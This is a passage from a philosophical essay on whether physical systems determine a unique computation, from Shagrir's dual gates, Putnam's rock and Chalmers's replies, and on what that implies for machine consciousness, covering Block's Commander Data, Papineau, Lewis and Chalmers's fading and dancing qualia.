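One kind of electronic gate has two inputs and one output. The output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. To describe the gate in zeros and ones, an engineer has to choose which voltage stands for which digit.

| Voltages in → out | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
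| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The middle column is the truth table of AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. The right-hand column is the truth table of OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Nothing in the gate makes one column more correct than the other. The same is true of larger circuits. If a circuit computes a function *f*(*x*) on the first reading, it computes ¬*f*(¬*x*) on the second, where ¬ swaps 0s and 1s.

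Ana could not rule out this same swap in Ben, and for the gate it only changes the labels. Both columns agree about which voltages are alike and which input voltages produce which output voltage. A universal rule can also distinguish the two voltages without using the digits, because a single low input makes the output low, whereas the output is high only when every input is high. A rule that assigns green to the voltage that a single input can force on the output, and red to the other, gives the same result for both columns.

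In some components, the two voltages have interchangeable roles. An inverter turns high into low and low into high, so swapping the voltages throughout its input-output table leaves the table unchanged. The same is true of a gate whose output matches the majority of its three inputs. In a circuit built only from these parts, a rule based on the pattern of causes and effects cannot determine which voltage corresponds to red.

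### Three voltages, two groups

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir (2022) describes gates for which the choice involves more than names. They respond to three levels of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The table gives the outputs of three such gates, P, Q and R. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the output.

| Inputs | Output of P | Output of Q | Output of R |
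|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | medium | high |
| high, medium | medium | high | medium |
| high, low | medium | high | low |
| medium, medium | medium | medium | medium |
| medium, low | medium | medium | low |
| low, low | low | low | low |

To read these gates in zeros and ones, we have to put two of the levels into one group. The function then depends on where the medium level goes. (XOR gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.)

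| Grouping | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium are 0, high is 1 | AND | XOR | AND |
| Low is 0, medium and high are 1 | OR | OR | AND |

When P receives one high and one medium input, the first grouping assigns them different digits and the second assigns them the same digit, so renaming the digits cannot make the groupings equivalent. For Q, the abstract functions also differ, since XOR outputs each digit in two of the four rows of its truth table and OR does not.

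P and Q, wired side by side to the same two inputs, add binary digits under the first grouping. When both inputs are high, P outputs high and Q outputs medium, which reads as 1 + 1 = 10, or two in binary. Under the second grouping, the same output voltages read as 11, and the circuit is a pair of OR gates that does not perform addition.

R poses a problem even though it computes AND under both groupings, because a single event in it can be assigned two colours. Suppose both inputs are medium, so that the output is medium too. This event is 0, 0 → 0 under the first grouping and 1, 1 → 1 under the second. The rule assigns green to the prevailing digit, which is 0 in an AND gate, and red to the other. The medium output is therefore green under the first grouping and red under the second, although the program and the rule are the same and the rule does not refer to voltages.

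Nobody supposes that a single gate sees colours, but the same construction works for larger systems. Shagrir argues that for any automaton made of such gates, engineers could build a system that carries out both that automaton and a different one with as many gates and as much memory. He thinks this is compatible with the laws of nature and probably feasible, though expensive. Shagrir reports that Fresco, Copeland and Wolf proved that the differences between the two readings have almost no chance of cancelling out once a function involves five or more dual gates.

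### What could select a grouping

Shagrir holds that a system's computation depends partly on what its states represent. Suppose a sensor's low and medium outputs both stand for apples and its high output stands for oranges. Its computation is then the one that groups low with medium. If someone moves the sensor to a place where the medium output stands for oranges, its computation becomes the one that groups medium with high, although nothing inside the sensor has changed.

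Several philosophers reply that the physical mechanism already fixes the computation. Joe Dewhurst takes the table of voltages to be the computational description and treats AND and OR as only uses people find for it. But then an electrical gate and a hydraulic one could not carry out the same computation, since water has no voltage. Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this problem by replacing the voltages with the labels A, B and C. The resulting three-valued table applies to pipes as well as wires, and both two-valued readings, AND and OR, can be derived from it.

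Shagrir objects that this separates systems that should count as computationally equivalent. For example, a sensor with three levels and a sensor with two might do the same job by the same two-valued method, but the three-valued description would still count them as computationally different.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir presses a similar objection against Frances Egan, a philosopher who thinks that what a state represents is not part of its computational identity. He asks why the OR description explains one device's success and the AND description another's, when the two devices contain the same physical gate. The difference must lie outside the gate, and he thinks it lies in what the voltages represent. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that external causes may lead us to describe the gate as representing something, but they do not determine what it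 computes. She thinks that once we have specified how the gate behaves under every voltage, there is nothing left to determine.

Egan seems right about the gate, since everyone in the dispute accepts the same voltage table. But a bridge must also specify which features of the table matter to experience. If all three levels matter, replacing a two-level part of someone's brain with a three-level part could change their experience, even if every thought and word stayed the same. Many computationalists hold their view because they deny this. If only a two-valued pattern matters, the bridge must specify which of the two patterns it is. If representation determines which one, moving a person to new surroundings could change their experience without changing anything in their brain. Some externalists about colour would accept that, but it departs from the theory that experience depends on computation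 alone.

Another response is to accept that the system carries out both computations. If a computation is enough for an experience, the system then has both experiences. Shagrir counts this against the idea that carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind, because one system might then have several minds at once. But there would still be a single correct mapping, which would assign each system a set of experiences. Carrying out two computations is therefore different from there being no fact about which computation a system carries out. How serious Shagrir's objection is depends on how many computations a system carries out.

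### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam argued that every ordinary object carries out every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs. Such an automaton consists of a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. We can then collect all its total states in the first minute under the name *s*₁, those in the second minute under *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. Define two further physical states:

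- *a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇;
- *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆.

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If we map *a* to A and *b* to B, the rock has followed the automaton's rule. For any other automaton, we can write down the states it would go through and group the rock's minutes to match them.

Putnam aimed this at functionalism. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, and the rock runs every automaton, then the rock has a mind like ours. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about the wall behind his desk, which he said was running the word processor WordStar under some description of its molecules. He concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems, that it is not intrinsic to physics, and that the claim that the brain is a computer lacks a clear sense.

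Chalmers does not press the objection that *a* is an absurdly gerrymandered state. He doubts that an objective line between natural and unnatural states could support this objection, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock satisfies the rule only by coincidence. For A to lead to B, the system would have to go into *b* however it had come to be in *a*. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. The rule also covers transitions that never occur. If the automaton has a state C that leads to D, some state of the rock must correspond to C, and from that state the rock would have to go into one corresponding to D. Putnam's construction matches only a single run of the automaton, so the rest of the automaton's rule has no physical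 counterpart.

Chalmers then shows that these conditions are easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays in whichever state it is put. Let [*i*, *j*] stand for clock state *i* and dial state *j*. Suppose also that an automaton has the rule that A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. With the dial at 1, [1, 1] maps to A, [2, 1] to B, [3, 1] to A and so on. This sequence never reaches C, so the mapping for dial state 2 starts there, with [1, 2] mapped to C, [2, 2] to A, [3, 2] to B and so on. The clock goes through its states whatever the conditions around it, and if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to A as the rule requires. The method works for every automaton without inputs.

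Adding inputs helps only to a limited extent. Shagrir explains that a system that also records its inputs can satisfy the rules of automata with inputs and outputs in the same way. Any two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs would then implement the same automata, whatever happens inside them, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism.

Chalmers traces the problem to the automaton's single, undivided states. He replaces each one with a combination of substates, one for each component, and calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. Each component's next substate depends on the present substates of the others. With 100 components that can each be in two substates, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and each has to lead to the right successor. A brain or a computer might be organised this way. Chalmers thinks a rock is not, though it may implement a trivial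 one-state automaton.

Some critics doubt that Chalmers's definition of implementation is strict enough. They would also require that each substate correspond to a separate part of the system, or that the physical states we group together resemble each other. The second requirement brings back the distinction between natural and unnatural groupings that Chalmers declined to use against Putnam.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against the reply. He defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a given program. If that series is what matters to experience, a rock would have any experience that running the program produces.

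If a wire fixed at high replaces the two-input gate when both inputs are high, every voltage stays the same. By Chalmers's standard, the gate computes AND but the wire does not, because the wire would have given the wrong output for other inputs. It is odd that an experience could depend on what a part would have done in circumstances that never arose. But a computationalist who drops that condition cannot exclude Putnam's rock, and "computation" then means only a sequence that someone can match to another. Requiring the unused transitions has the smaller drawback, and it follows ordinary usage, in which a calculator stuck on 4 isn't adding when someone enters 2 + 2.

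### How many readings survive

If we accept Chalmers's conditions, a system implements only a few kinds of computation rather than all of them, but always more than one. A system that implements a complex automaton also implements the simpler ones we get by ignoring some of the distinctions among its states.

Gate P is small enough that we can count the computations it carries out. We can divide its three levels into two groups in three ways. Grouping low with high fails because the output then doesn't depend on the digits alone. High with low gives medium and high with high doesn't, though both pairs of inputs stand for the same digits. The other two groupings work, and each allows two ways of assigning the digits. The gate also computes the full three-valued table.

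| Rival readings | How they differ | Different experiences? |
|---|---|---|
| High is 1, or high is 0 | Names of the digits | No, only a relabelling |
| Medium with low, or medium with high | Which voltages count as the same | Possibly |
| Three values, or two | How many distinctions matter | Possibly |
| Clock and dial, as any automaton without inputs | Everything | Yes, if such an automaton is enough for a mind |

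The readings in the last row are the most numerous and the easiest to dismiss, since one can deny that an automaton without inputs or components is ever enough for experience. The readings in the two middle rows are harder to dismiss, because both groupings of P satisfy Chalmers's conditions. Each reflects what the gate does and would do, with nothing contrived about the voltages. A computationalist can choose between them only by adding a rule about grouping, and no evidence an outsider could gather about the gate would show which rule is right.

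Engineers would have to design such a circuit on purpose, and nothing suggests that human brains consist of gates like P. The examples refute the general claim that a system's physics always determines a single computation. It could still be true that only one reading of a particular brain is rich enough to count as a mind.

### Oesterheld's doubt and the two buttons

In 2017, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld met the same difficulty when considering how an agent that wants to choose well works out which possible worlds it might be in. Suppose the agent begins with five equally likely models of the world. It rules out two that contain no agents and a third whose agent observes something different, so it gives the remaining two a probability of 1/2 each. To do this, the agent has to recognise itself in a description of particles or tiles, and Oesterheld suspects that it can't do so objectively.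 He thinks claims that a physical process carries out a certain algorithm are probably neither true nor false, and he sees no way to test them.

His One Button Per World problem shows how much can depend on this. There are two possible worlds, only one of which is real. Each contains an agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button produces 1 unit of value in the first world and −50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world carries out your algorithm, and you must decide whether to press the button.

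If the agent in the second world also counts as you, you can't tell which world you are in. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected value of pressing is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−50) = −24.5, so you shouldn't press. If that agent doesn't count as you, the fact that you exist rules out the second world, and pressing earns you 1 unit for certain. The two cases differ only in the bridge, not in the physical descriptions of the worlds.

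Someone who thinks that one bridge is correct but doesn't know which can assign a probability to each candidate. Let *q* be the probability that the second agent counts as you. Given that you exist, the odds between the two worlds are then 1 to *q*, so pressing is worthwhile only if 1 − 50*q* is positive, which means *q* must be below 2%. If Oesterheld is right that there is no fact about which bridge is correct, *q* isn't the probability of anything, and this calculation can't be done.

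His argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. The absence of a test establishes underdetermination, but inferring indeterminacy requires a further premise, such as Quine's view of which facts there are. A commenter wrote that if the existence of agents isn't objective, there is no objectively correct decision theory either. Oesterheld largely agreed and compared decision theories to axioms, which nobody can justify without assuming something else. The commenter replied that an unprovable starting point can still be right or wrong about reality.

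### Going by output

Oesterheld considers a behaviourist way to supply the missing relation, in which a physical process carries out a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. Treutlein (2017) shared a post from Oesterheld's blog about this approach in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*.

In his first discussion, Oesterheld rejects the behaviourist test as an account of experience, using two sorting methods as an example. Given the list 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort moves each number in turn to its place among those before it, producing 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both methods give the same result for every list, so the test cannot distinguish them. But they go through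 different steps, and in that sense, Oesterheld says, they have very different "subjective experiences" (the scare quotes are his). He adds that a correlation between two processes is a table of joint probabilities, which no single number can summarise, so it is unclear how to turn the correlation into a degree of implementation.

The test suits decisions better than experience. If another agent's choice always matches yours, you should take that into account when you choose, whatever steps the other agent goes through, but what it is like to be that agent might depend on those steps. The test also requires somebody to interpret the output, because a high voltage from the two-input gate correlates perfectly with both the answer 1 from AND and the answer 0 from OR.

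### Choosing without a bridge

Oesterheld's alternative is a decision rule that doesn't require you to work out which physical systems are you. It builds on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be gladdest to learn you had taken. Oesterheld adds an imaginary agent to every model of the world. This agent has no causal contact with anything else, and he calls it a logical zombie, a term he takes from Benja Fallenstein. You reason as though you were certainly the zombie, and judge each action by what it would indicate about the real agents whose choices correlate with yours.

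The zombie exists in every model, so your own existence never rules out a model. In One Button Per World, you therefore don't press the button, because the second world might be real. This holds even if the second world obviously contains nothing that carries out your algorithm, as long as what happens there correlates with your choice. Oesterheld finds this counterintuitive and concedes that the rule could be described as a very wrong bridge, since it maps your algorithm to a fiction instead of the systems that really carry it out.

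With this rule, an agent can choose without a bridge, at least if it already knows what it values. The rule doesn't help an agent that cares about what others feel. If the payoff of −50 were somebody's pain, the agent would need a bridge to know that the button caused any pain.

### Minds as interpretations

Oesterheld cites Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering and holds that seeing a mind in a physical system is a matter of interpretation. On such a view, nothing settles whether gate R's medium output is the state that goes with red or with green, even though physics determines what the gate does with every voltage.

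An interpretivist can still prefer some readings to others, such as a reading that fits all six rows of the table over one that fits a single run, or a short rule over a long list. But the interpreter supplies these standards, much as Ana supplied the choice of universal machine when she compared the lengths of two bridges.

If a machine is in agony on one reading and feels nothing on the other, an interpretivist might treat it with as much care as somebody who gives each reading a probability of one half. But she would see no reason to investigate which reading is right, because she doesn't think there is an answer.

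This view has trouble with one's own case. Ana doesn't learn that she sees red by interpreting her brain. If her seeing red required an interpreter, that interpreter would be another physical system whose mind needed an interpreter, and so on without end. Interpretivists can avoid this regress by denying that Ana's experience is a fact beyond the physical ones, and treating her conviction that she sees red as a physical state that people describe in mental terms. That is consistent, but it gives up the first-person access that let an agent test a bridge. Someone who keeps that access has to accept that at least one mind exists without interpretation, and then needs a reason to think other minds are different.

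### Kosoy's bridge transform

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, and Alexander Appel have proposed a definition meant to determine which programs a universe runs, as part of a theory they call infra-Bayesian physicalism. They avoid choosing an encoding by asking whether the physical world would look different if a program had given a different output.

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a hypothesis is a belief about which pairs of *y* and *x* are possible and how likely they are. Here *y* is a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program on some list, and *x* is a physical state. The bridge transform adds a set α to each pair, which contains *y* and every other computational universe that the physical state doesn't distinguish from *y*. Kosoy and Appel call a program physically realised if all the members of α give it the same output.

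The transform tests a belief about *y*, α and *x* by changing *y* in every possible way and discarding the cases in which the new *y* falls outside α. It accepts the belief if what remains after each change is still a belief that the original hypothesis allows. The idea is that we may freely alter any computational fact that isn't reflected in physics.

For one program whose output is 0 or 1, this gives a simple formula. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the physical predictions for the two outputs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If nothing else is known about the output,

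highest possible probability that the program is not realised = 1 − *d*.

Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. Then *d* is 0.6, and the probability that the program is unrealised is at most 0.4. If a rock would be the same whatever a program's output was, then *d* is 0, and the program may be entirely absent from the rock. The formula doesn't depend on which physical state stands for 1, so swapping 0 and 1 makes no difference.

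The result depends heavily on the condition about what else is known. Suppose you assign ordinary probabilities of exactly 0.5 to each output, and the rock is unrelated to the program. Suppose you also give 0.1 of the probability to the case where the output is 0 and the program is not realised. Since the physics there doesn't depend on the output, the test lets you change the output to 1. The probability of a 1 becomes 0.6, but your hypothesis allows only 0.5, so the belief fails. Any amount above zero fails for the same reason. The transform then implies that practically every program is certainly realised, which is as bad as Putnam's result.

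Kosoy and Appel avoid this problem by using Knightian uncertainty, in which one doesn't assign definite probabilities. They represent it by a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by the distribution that is worst for it. If the set contains every possible probability for the output, 0.6 is allowed and the belief passes. Kosoy explains that asking whether the universe is running a program makes sense only if one is uncertain about the result in this way. If one already knows the result, as with 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

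The definition therefore depends on what a reasoner considers possible. An agent that is certain merge sort and insertion sort always agree cannot treat the result of one as registered and the result of the other as not. It is also strange to ask how the world would look if a program gave a different output, because a program's output is a mathematical fact. Two people could agree about every particle in a brain and still answer that question differently. The transform would yield one correct bridge only if there were a fact about which of their hypotheses is right, and the theory takes the hypotheses as given.

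A bridge also needs to establish both which programs are realised and which are not, and the transform can only do the first. It can never rule a program out, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal something that depends on that program. An agent might regard some computations as agony and want fewer of them. If it judges plans by the worst case, it has to assume the agony occurs whatever it does, because it can never rule out that the agony is already occurring. Preventing agony therefore has no effect on how it judges any plan.

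Under the resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make things worse. A selfish agent of this kind must regard its own death as the worst outcome and extra copies of itself as neutral or good. People do not think this way, since we can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy considers the principle the strongest objection to the theory and writes that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange.

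## A robot that works like a person but is made of something else

Even if the problem of implementation were solved and everyone agreed on how each system is organised, two systems could still share an organisation but consist of different materials, as Cai and Dai did with their reversed voltages. Bridges based on functional role could then give different answers from bridges based on the realiser. Studying people doesn't help decide between them, because in people the role and the realiser occur together.

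### Commander Data

Block (2002) separates them in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* using the example of Commander Data, an android officer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court has to decide whether a scientist may switch Data off and take him apart without knowing if he can put him back together.

Block's version of Data shares our functional organisation only as far as common sense describes it. For example, pain makes him moan when it would make us moan. But he need not follow the regularities that psychologists know and common sense doesn't include, such as that the stronger a stimulus is, the larger a change in it must be for us to notice. His brain is etched silicon, and the parts that play the role of our conscious states have nothing physical in common with our brain mechanisms except properties that ordinary objects also have, such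 as containing molecules.

Block includes the last condition to rule out discoveries that would weaken the case for thinking that Data feels pain, even if his functional organisation were exactly what we thought it was. For example, the state that plays the role of pain in Data might turn out to be one that regulates the pituitary gland in us and that we never feel.

His argument has four premises:

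1. We have no reason to think that everything with our commonsense organisation shares some deep physical property, so for all we know, Data is possible.
2. Having that organisation is a reason to attribute consciousness, but further discoveries can cancel it.
3. A fundamentally different make-up does not by itself justify the belief that Data lacks consciousness.
4. We have no conception of anything that would justify believing that Data is conscious, or that he isn't.

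Block uses "justification" to mean something weaker than certainty but strong enough for knowledge. According to premise 4, we lack the evidence and can't even describe what it would be. Block admits he has no argument for this premise that he is happy with, and hopes the reader will come to find it obvious. We can test the premise by proposing some evidence.

Scientists might look for laws of consciousness in humans and check whether Data obeys them. Human senses follow a power law, in which the perceived strength of a stimulus is its physical strength raised to some exponent. With an exponent of one half, for example, a light has to be four times as strong to look twice as bright. If Data's reports didn't fit any such law, that would be evidence that he isn't conscious, unless the law only reflects how neurons work. But to find out whether it does, we would already need to know whether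 beings like Data are conscious, which is what we were trying to use the law to find out.

Someone could also connect her brain to Data's and see through his eyes. Block thinks this might be some evidence that Data is conscious, but not enough, because her brain could be supplying whatever his lacks. We also can't argue that Data must be conscious because consciousness helps cause the same behaviour in us. Fluid helps cause a hydraulic computer's behaviour, but an electronic computer can carry out the same calculations without any fluid.

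The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objects that behaviour matters only as evidence of what is inside. We think babies are conscious, even though they function very differently from adults, because they share our biology. We would have little reason to think that a robot that copied a baby's behaviour was conscious. McLaughlin concludes that once we learn what Data is made of, we should deny that he is conscious. Block agrees that shared biology is a large part of our reason for believing that other humans have minds, but he doesn't think it is the whole reason. Data and humans might behave alike because both are conscious, even if consciousness consists of something different in each.

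Block accepts that we might one day understand human consciousness well enough to see what else could have it. But he thinks the science starts from creatures like us, so it has no obvious way to extend its conclusions to creatures that don't share our physical properties. He has kept to this position. In January 2026, the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him on the podcast Mindscape about whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. Block objects that computationalism ignores the possibility that the biological mechanisms matter too. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, holds a similar view of artificial intelligence. He argues that our evidence about what consciousness consists of is so limited that agnosticism is the only justifiable stance, and that a valid test will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

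### Two kinds of physicalism that allow Data to be conscious

Data is also a problem for physicalists, who seem to need a physical property that he shares with us. Block finds two candidates. On the view he calls disjunctivism, consciousness is the property of having either our physical realiser or Data's. On superficialism, it is the commonsense functional organisation itself.

Block argues that we could never have a good reason to accept either view, though he has no evidence against them. We believe that water is H₂O because this explains things such as why ice floats. As the molecules slow down, they lock into an open lattice that is less dense than the liquid. "Either our realiser or Data's" explains nothing comparable. Molten glass also hardens as it cools, but without forming a lattice. Scientists treat this as a different process from freezing, rather than defining freezing as "forming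 a lattice or hardening like glass".

Superficialism has a different weakness. Suppose psychologists discover that pain makes sounds seem higher in pitch. If pain just is the state that common sense describes, this fact may help to explain why people in pain say "ouch", but not why sounds seem higher to them, since the common-sense description of pain doesn't include that effect. It would be odd for the two effects to need different kinds of explanation.

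The only physicalist hypothesis we can imagine supporting is therefore that all conscious beings share some deep physical property, which Data by stipulation lacks. So a physicalist's working assumption is that Data isn't conscious, but she has to admit that the question is open. Block calls this the harder problem of consciousness. He doesn't take it as a reason to decide against Data, who could tell the court that he has no idea how to find out whether its members are conscious either.

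This is underdetermination, in the sense used for Cai's observer. Block thinks that experience is real, and that there may be a fact about Data's experience even if no one can find it.

### Papineau's claim that there is nothing to find out

The British philosopher David Papineau thinks there is no such fact. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he imagines that scientists have found a physical property P that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. If we describe the causal organisation of P and leave out the materials, we get a structural property S that fits the same reports perfectly. A "silicon doppelganger" built to have S without P will say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it with a pin.

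We can't use the doppelganger's words to find out whether pain is S or P, because we would have to know the answer before we could interpret them. If pain is S, the doppelganger is reporting a pain. If pain is P, its words mean something else, because it has no pain for them to refer to. We also know in advance that it will say them. Papineau says the same of a person whose pain mechanisms surgeons have replaced with a silicon equivalent. He also imagines that men and women turn out to have different neurons doing the same job in pain. Women could then trust other women's reports of pain, but they couldn't be sure that men meant the same thing by the word.

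His argument runs as follows:

1. Experiences are material properties, meaning that each is either a physical property or one that the physical facts determine.
2. In normal humans, P and S always occur together, so everything that people report fits both.
3. A being with S but not P will give the same reports whether or not it is in pain.
4. The concept of pain refers to what we use it to track in human beings, and nothing in that use, or anywhere else, favours P over S.
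5. So there is no fact about whether "pain" refers to P or to S, and no fact about whether the doppelganger is in pain.

Premises 2 and 3 show only that we can't find out the answer. Papineau says explicitly that a question we can't answer can still have an answer, so he needs premise 4, a separate account of how the concept of pain gets its reference, to move from underdetermination to indeterminacy. Premise 1 supports this step by ruling out anything else that pain might be.

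He compares the case to an Inuit word for whale oil. When traders brought a petroleum product that looked and burned like whale oil, did the word apply to it? If it referred to a substance from whales, no. If it referred to anything with the right look and use, yes. Nobody had ever needed to choose, so there may be no answer. (P and S are also only two of the candidates. There is a whole series of structural properties, depending on how much detail we leave out, and some philosophers would add a person's surroundings or history.)

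In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, a later paper about a related dispute, Brown and Papineau explain why such gaps should be common. All atoms have nuclei, so chemists pick out the same particles whether or not having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, and they have no reason to decide. Such a gap does no harm until someone meets a case that fits one meaning but not the other. On this account, it would be surprising if a concept that humans developed for humans already settled whether it applies to something made of silicon.

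### Whether the question is only about a word

Papineau responds to the obvious objection that either it feels like something to be the doppelganger or it doesn't, whatever words we use. He says that the doppelganger definitely feels however it feels, but that it is vague whether this is similar enough to human pain to count as "pain". He extends the point to "conscious" and even to "like something to be", and sees no reason to expect these phrases to draw a sharp line somewhere among cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones.

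This makes Papineau's indeterminacy milder than it sounds. The bridge that assigns pain to P and the one that assigns it to S imply opposite answers about whether the doppelganger feels pain, but if he is right, the doppelganger is the same either way. The bridges differ only in how they make a vague word precise, so switching from one to the other is close to relabelling.

Deciding what a word covers would not settle how to treat anyone. Brown and Papineau point out that however we define "free will", we can still ask whether people deserve punishment for what the laws of physics led them to do. Similarly, the court could rule that "pain" doesn't cover Data's states and still have to ask whether it is wrong to take him apart.

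Block disputes the comparison with whale oil. If "oil" is unclear, we can introduce the term "oily stuff" for anything with the look and use of oil, and no question remains. But if we introduce a narrow word for consciousness that excludes silicon by definition, we can still wonder whether what Data has feels the same as what that word refers to in us. Block accepts that there may be borderline cases of consciousness, perhaps including fish, but sees no reason why Data must be one.

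Papineau thinks that this further question only seems to be a real one. We often think about an experience by having it or imagining it, much as we talk about a word by using the word itself in quotation marks. Any description in terms of brains or causes then seems to leave the experience out, so we suppose that pain is something extra, which the doppelganger either has or lacks.

Much depends on what Ana picks out when she attends to her pain and thinks "*this* feeling". Block thinks she picks out a way of feeling, which others either share or don't. Brown and Papineau argue that pointing needs some further idea of what kind of thing is meant. They use the example of someone holding up a shoe and saying "that", which could mean this shoe, shoes of this type, shoes in general or the leather. Ana can supply such an idea by saying that she means how the pain feels. Block and Papineau disagree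 about whether that is enough to choose between P and S.

Recent writers on AI tend to take Block's side without arguing for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), assumes that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and that social or linguistic consensus doesn't determine it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar assumption in *AI and Consciousness* (2026).

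Another objection comes from José Luis Bermúdez, who argued that Papineau can't hold both that experiences are identical to physical properties and that our concepts of them are vague. If pain is P, then the concept of pain would seem to refer definitely to P. Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, replies that Papineau can treat this as one of the puzzles that come with any kind of vagueness, or avoid it by changing his theory slightly. Supervaluation counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Pain is P" is neither true nor false, because one way of making "pain" precise makes it true and another makes it false. "Pain is either P or S" is true both ways. Papineau can therefore say that pain is a material property without being able to say which.

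### Letting the more natural property win

One way to resist premise 4 comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, who held that what a word refers to depends on more than how we use it. For example, everything anyone has correctly called "green" so far has also had the property of being green if examined before 2100 and blue otherwise, but nobody thinks the word might refer to that property. Lewis explained this by saying that being green is a more natural property, one that marks a real similarity among things. In his view, when several candidates fit our use equally well, the word refers to the most natural one.

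If P is more natural than S, then "pain" has referred to P all along and the doppelganger is not in pain, but if S is more natural, the doppelganger is in pain. Either way, there would be a fact about whether it is in pain, even if nobody ever found out which property is more natural.

Lewis thought of natural properties as those with short definitions in terms of the fundamental properties of physics. This resembles using program length to choose a bridge. Lewis's scheme has the advantage that the world determines which properties are fundamental, and so which language to use when measuring the length of a definition, whereas program length depends on a choice of universal machine.

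His idea works well against contrived candidates, such as Block's "either our realiser or Data's", but it is much less clear that it separates P from S. A definition of P would have to describe an enormous arrangement of particles, while a definition of S leaves out the particles but has to list all the causal relations. The many versions of S differ only in how much detail they keep. Since naturalness comes in degrees, several candidates might be almost equally natural. Brown and Papineau accept that reference may be attracted to some properties more than others, but deny that this attraction alone can fix reference.

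Papineau mentions other possible ways to decide between P and S. For example, some philosophers argue that only strictly physical events have the causal power that pains have, which would favour P, but he doubts that S lacks this power.

As Block reports Lewis's view, whether an alien is in pain depends on which population it belongs to, and if it belongs to no definite population, there is no definite answer. Lewis did not decide about pain itself by asking which property is more natural overall. Block finds it especially strange that, on Lewis's view, a creature physically just like you, in a state just like one of your pains, would not be in pain if it belonged to a sufficiently different population.

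### A law that connects experience with organisation

Dualists reject premise 1. If pain is distinct from both P and S, a law of nature could connect it with one of them, just as other laws connect mass with gravity. The doppelganger would then be in pain or not, whatever our words meant. Papineau largely grants this, but he rejects dualism because physical events already have sufficient physical causes. A non-physical pain would therefore have no physical effects, such as making someone moan.

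A law would settle the fact but give us no way to discover it, because every observation of human beings fits a law about P as well as a law about S. A dualist therefore needs another reason to prefer one law. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) offers two thought experiments in favour of S ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). They defend Chalmers's principle that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, where "fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system would do. In a brain, that probably means neuron by neuron.

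Suppose the principle is false, and that a silicon robot with exactly your organisation has no experiences. We replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did, using tiny devices to convert signals on the way in and out. Then we replace a neighbouring neuron, connect the two chips directly, and continue through all 100 billion or so. The series starts with you watching a basketball game with a headache, amid noise and bright uniforms, and ends with the robot, which says the same things but by assumption has no experiences.

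Experience might vanish all at once somewhere along the way. Exchanging a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could then switch a whole field of experience on and off. No known law of nature contains a jump like that. The other possibility is that experience fades. Someone partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would then see a tepid pink, hear a distant rumble and have only a twinge of a headache. But Joe would say that the uniforms are bright red, complain about the noise and judge that his head is throbbing. He would be rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it.

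### The switch

The fading qualia argument is about whether a silicon system has any experience at all. The dancing qualia argument also covers the case in which the system has different experiences from ours, such as blue where we have red.

If a brain is replaced with silicon in ten equal stages, and the first system sees red while the last sees blue, the experience must change along the way. If a person can just tell apart 20 steps between red and blue, at least one stage must cover two or more steps, which is a difference people can normally see. The systems before and after that stage, A and B, differ in no more than a tenth of the brain, where A has a neural circuit and B has a silicon one.

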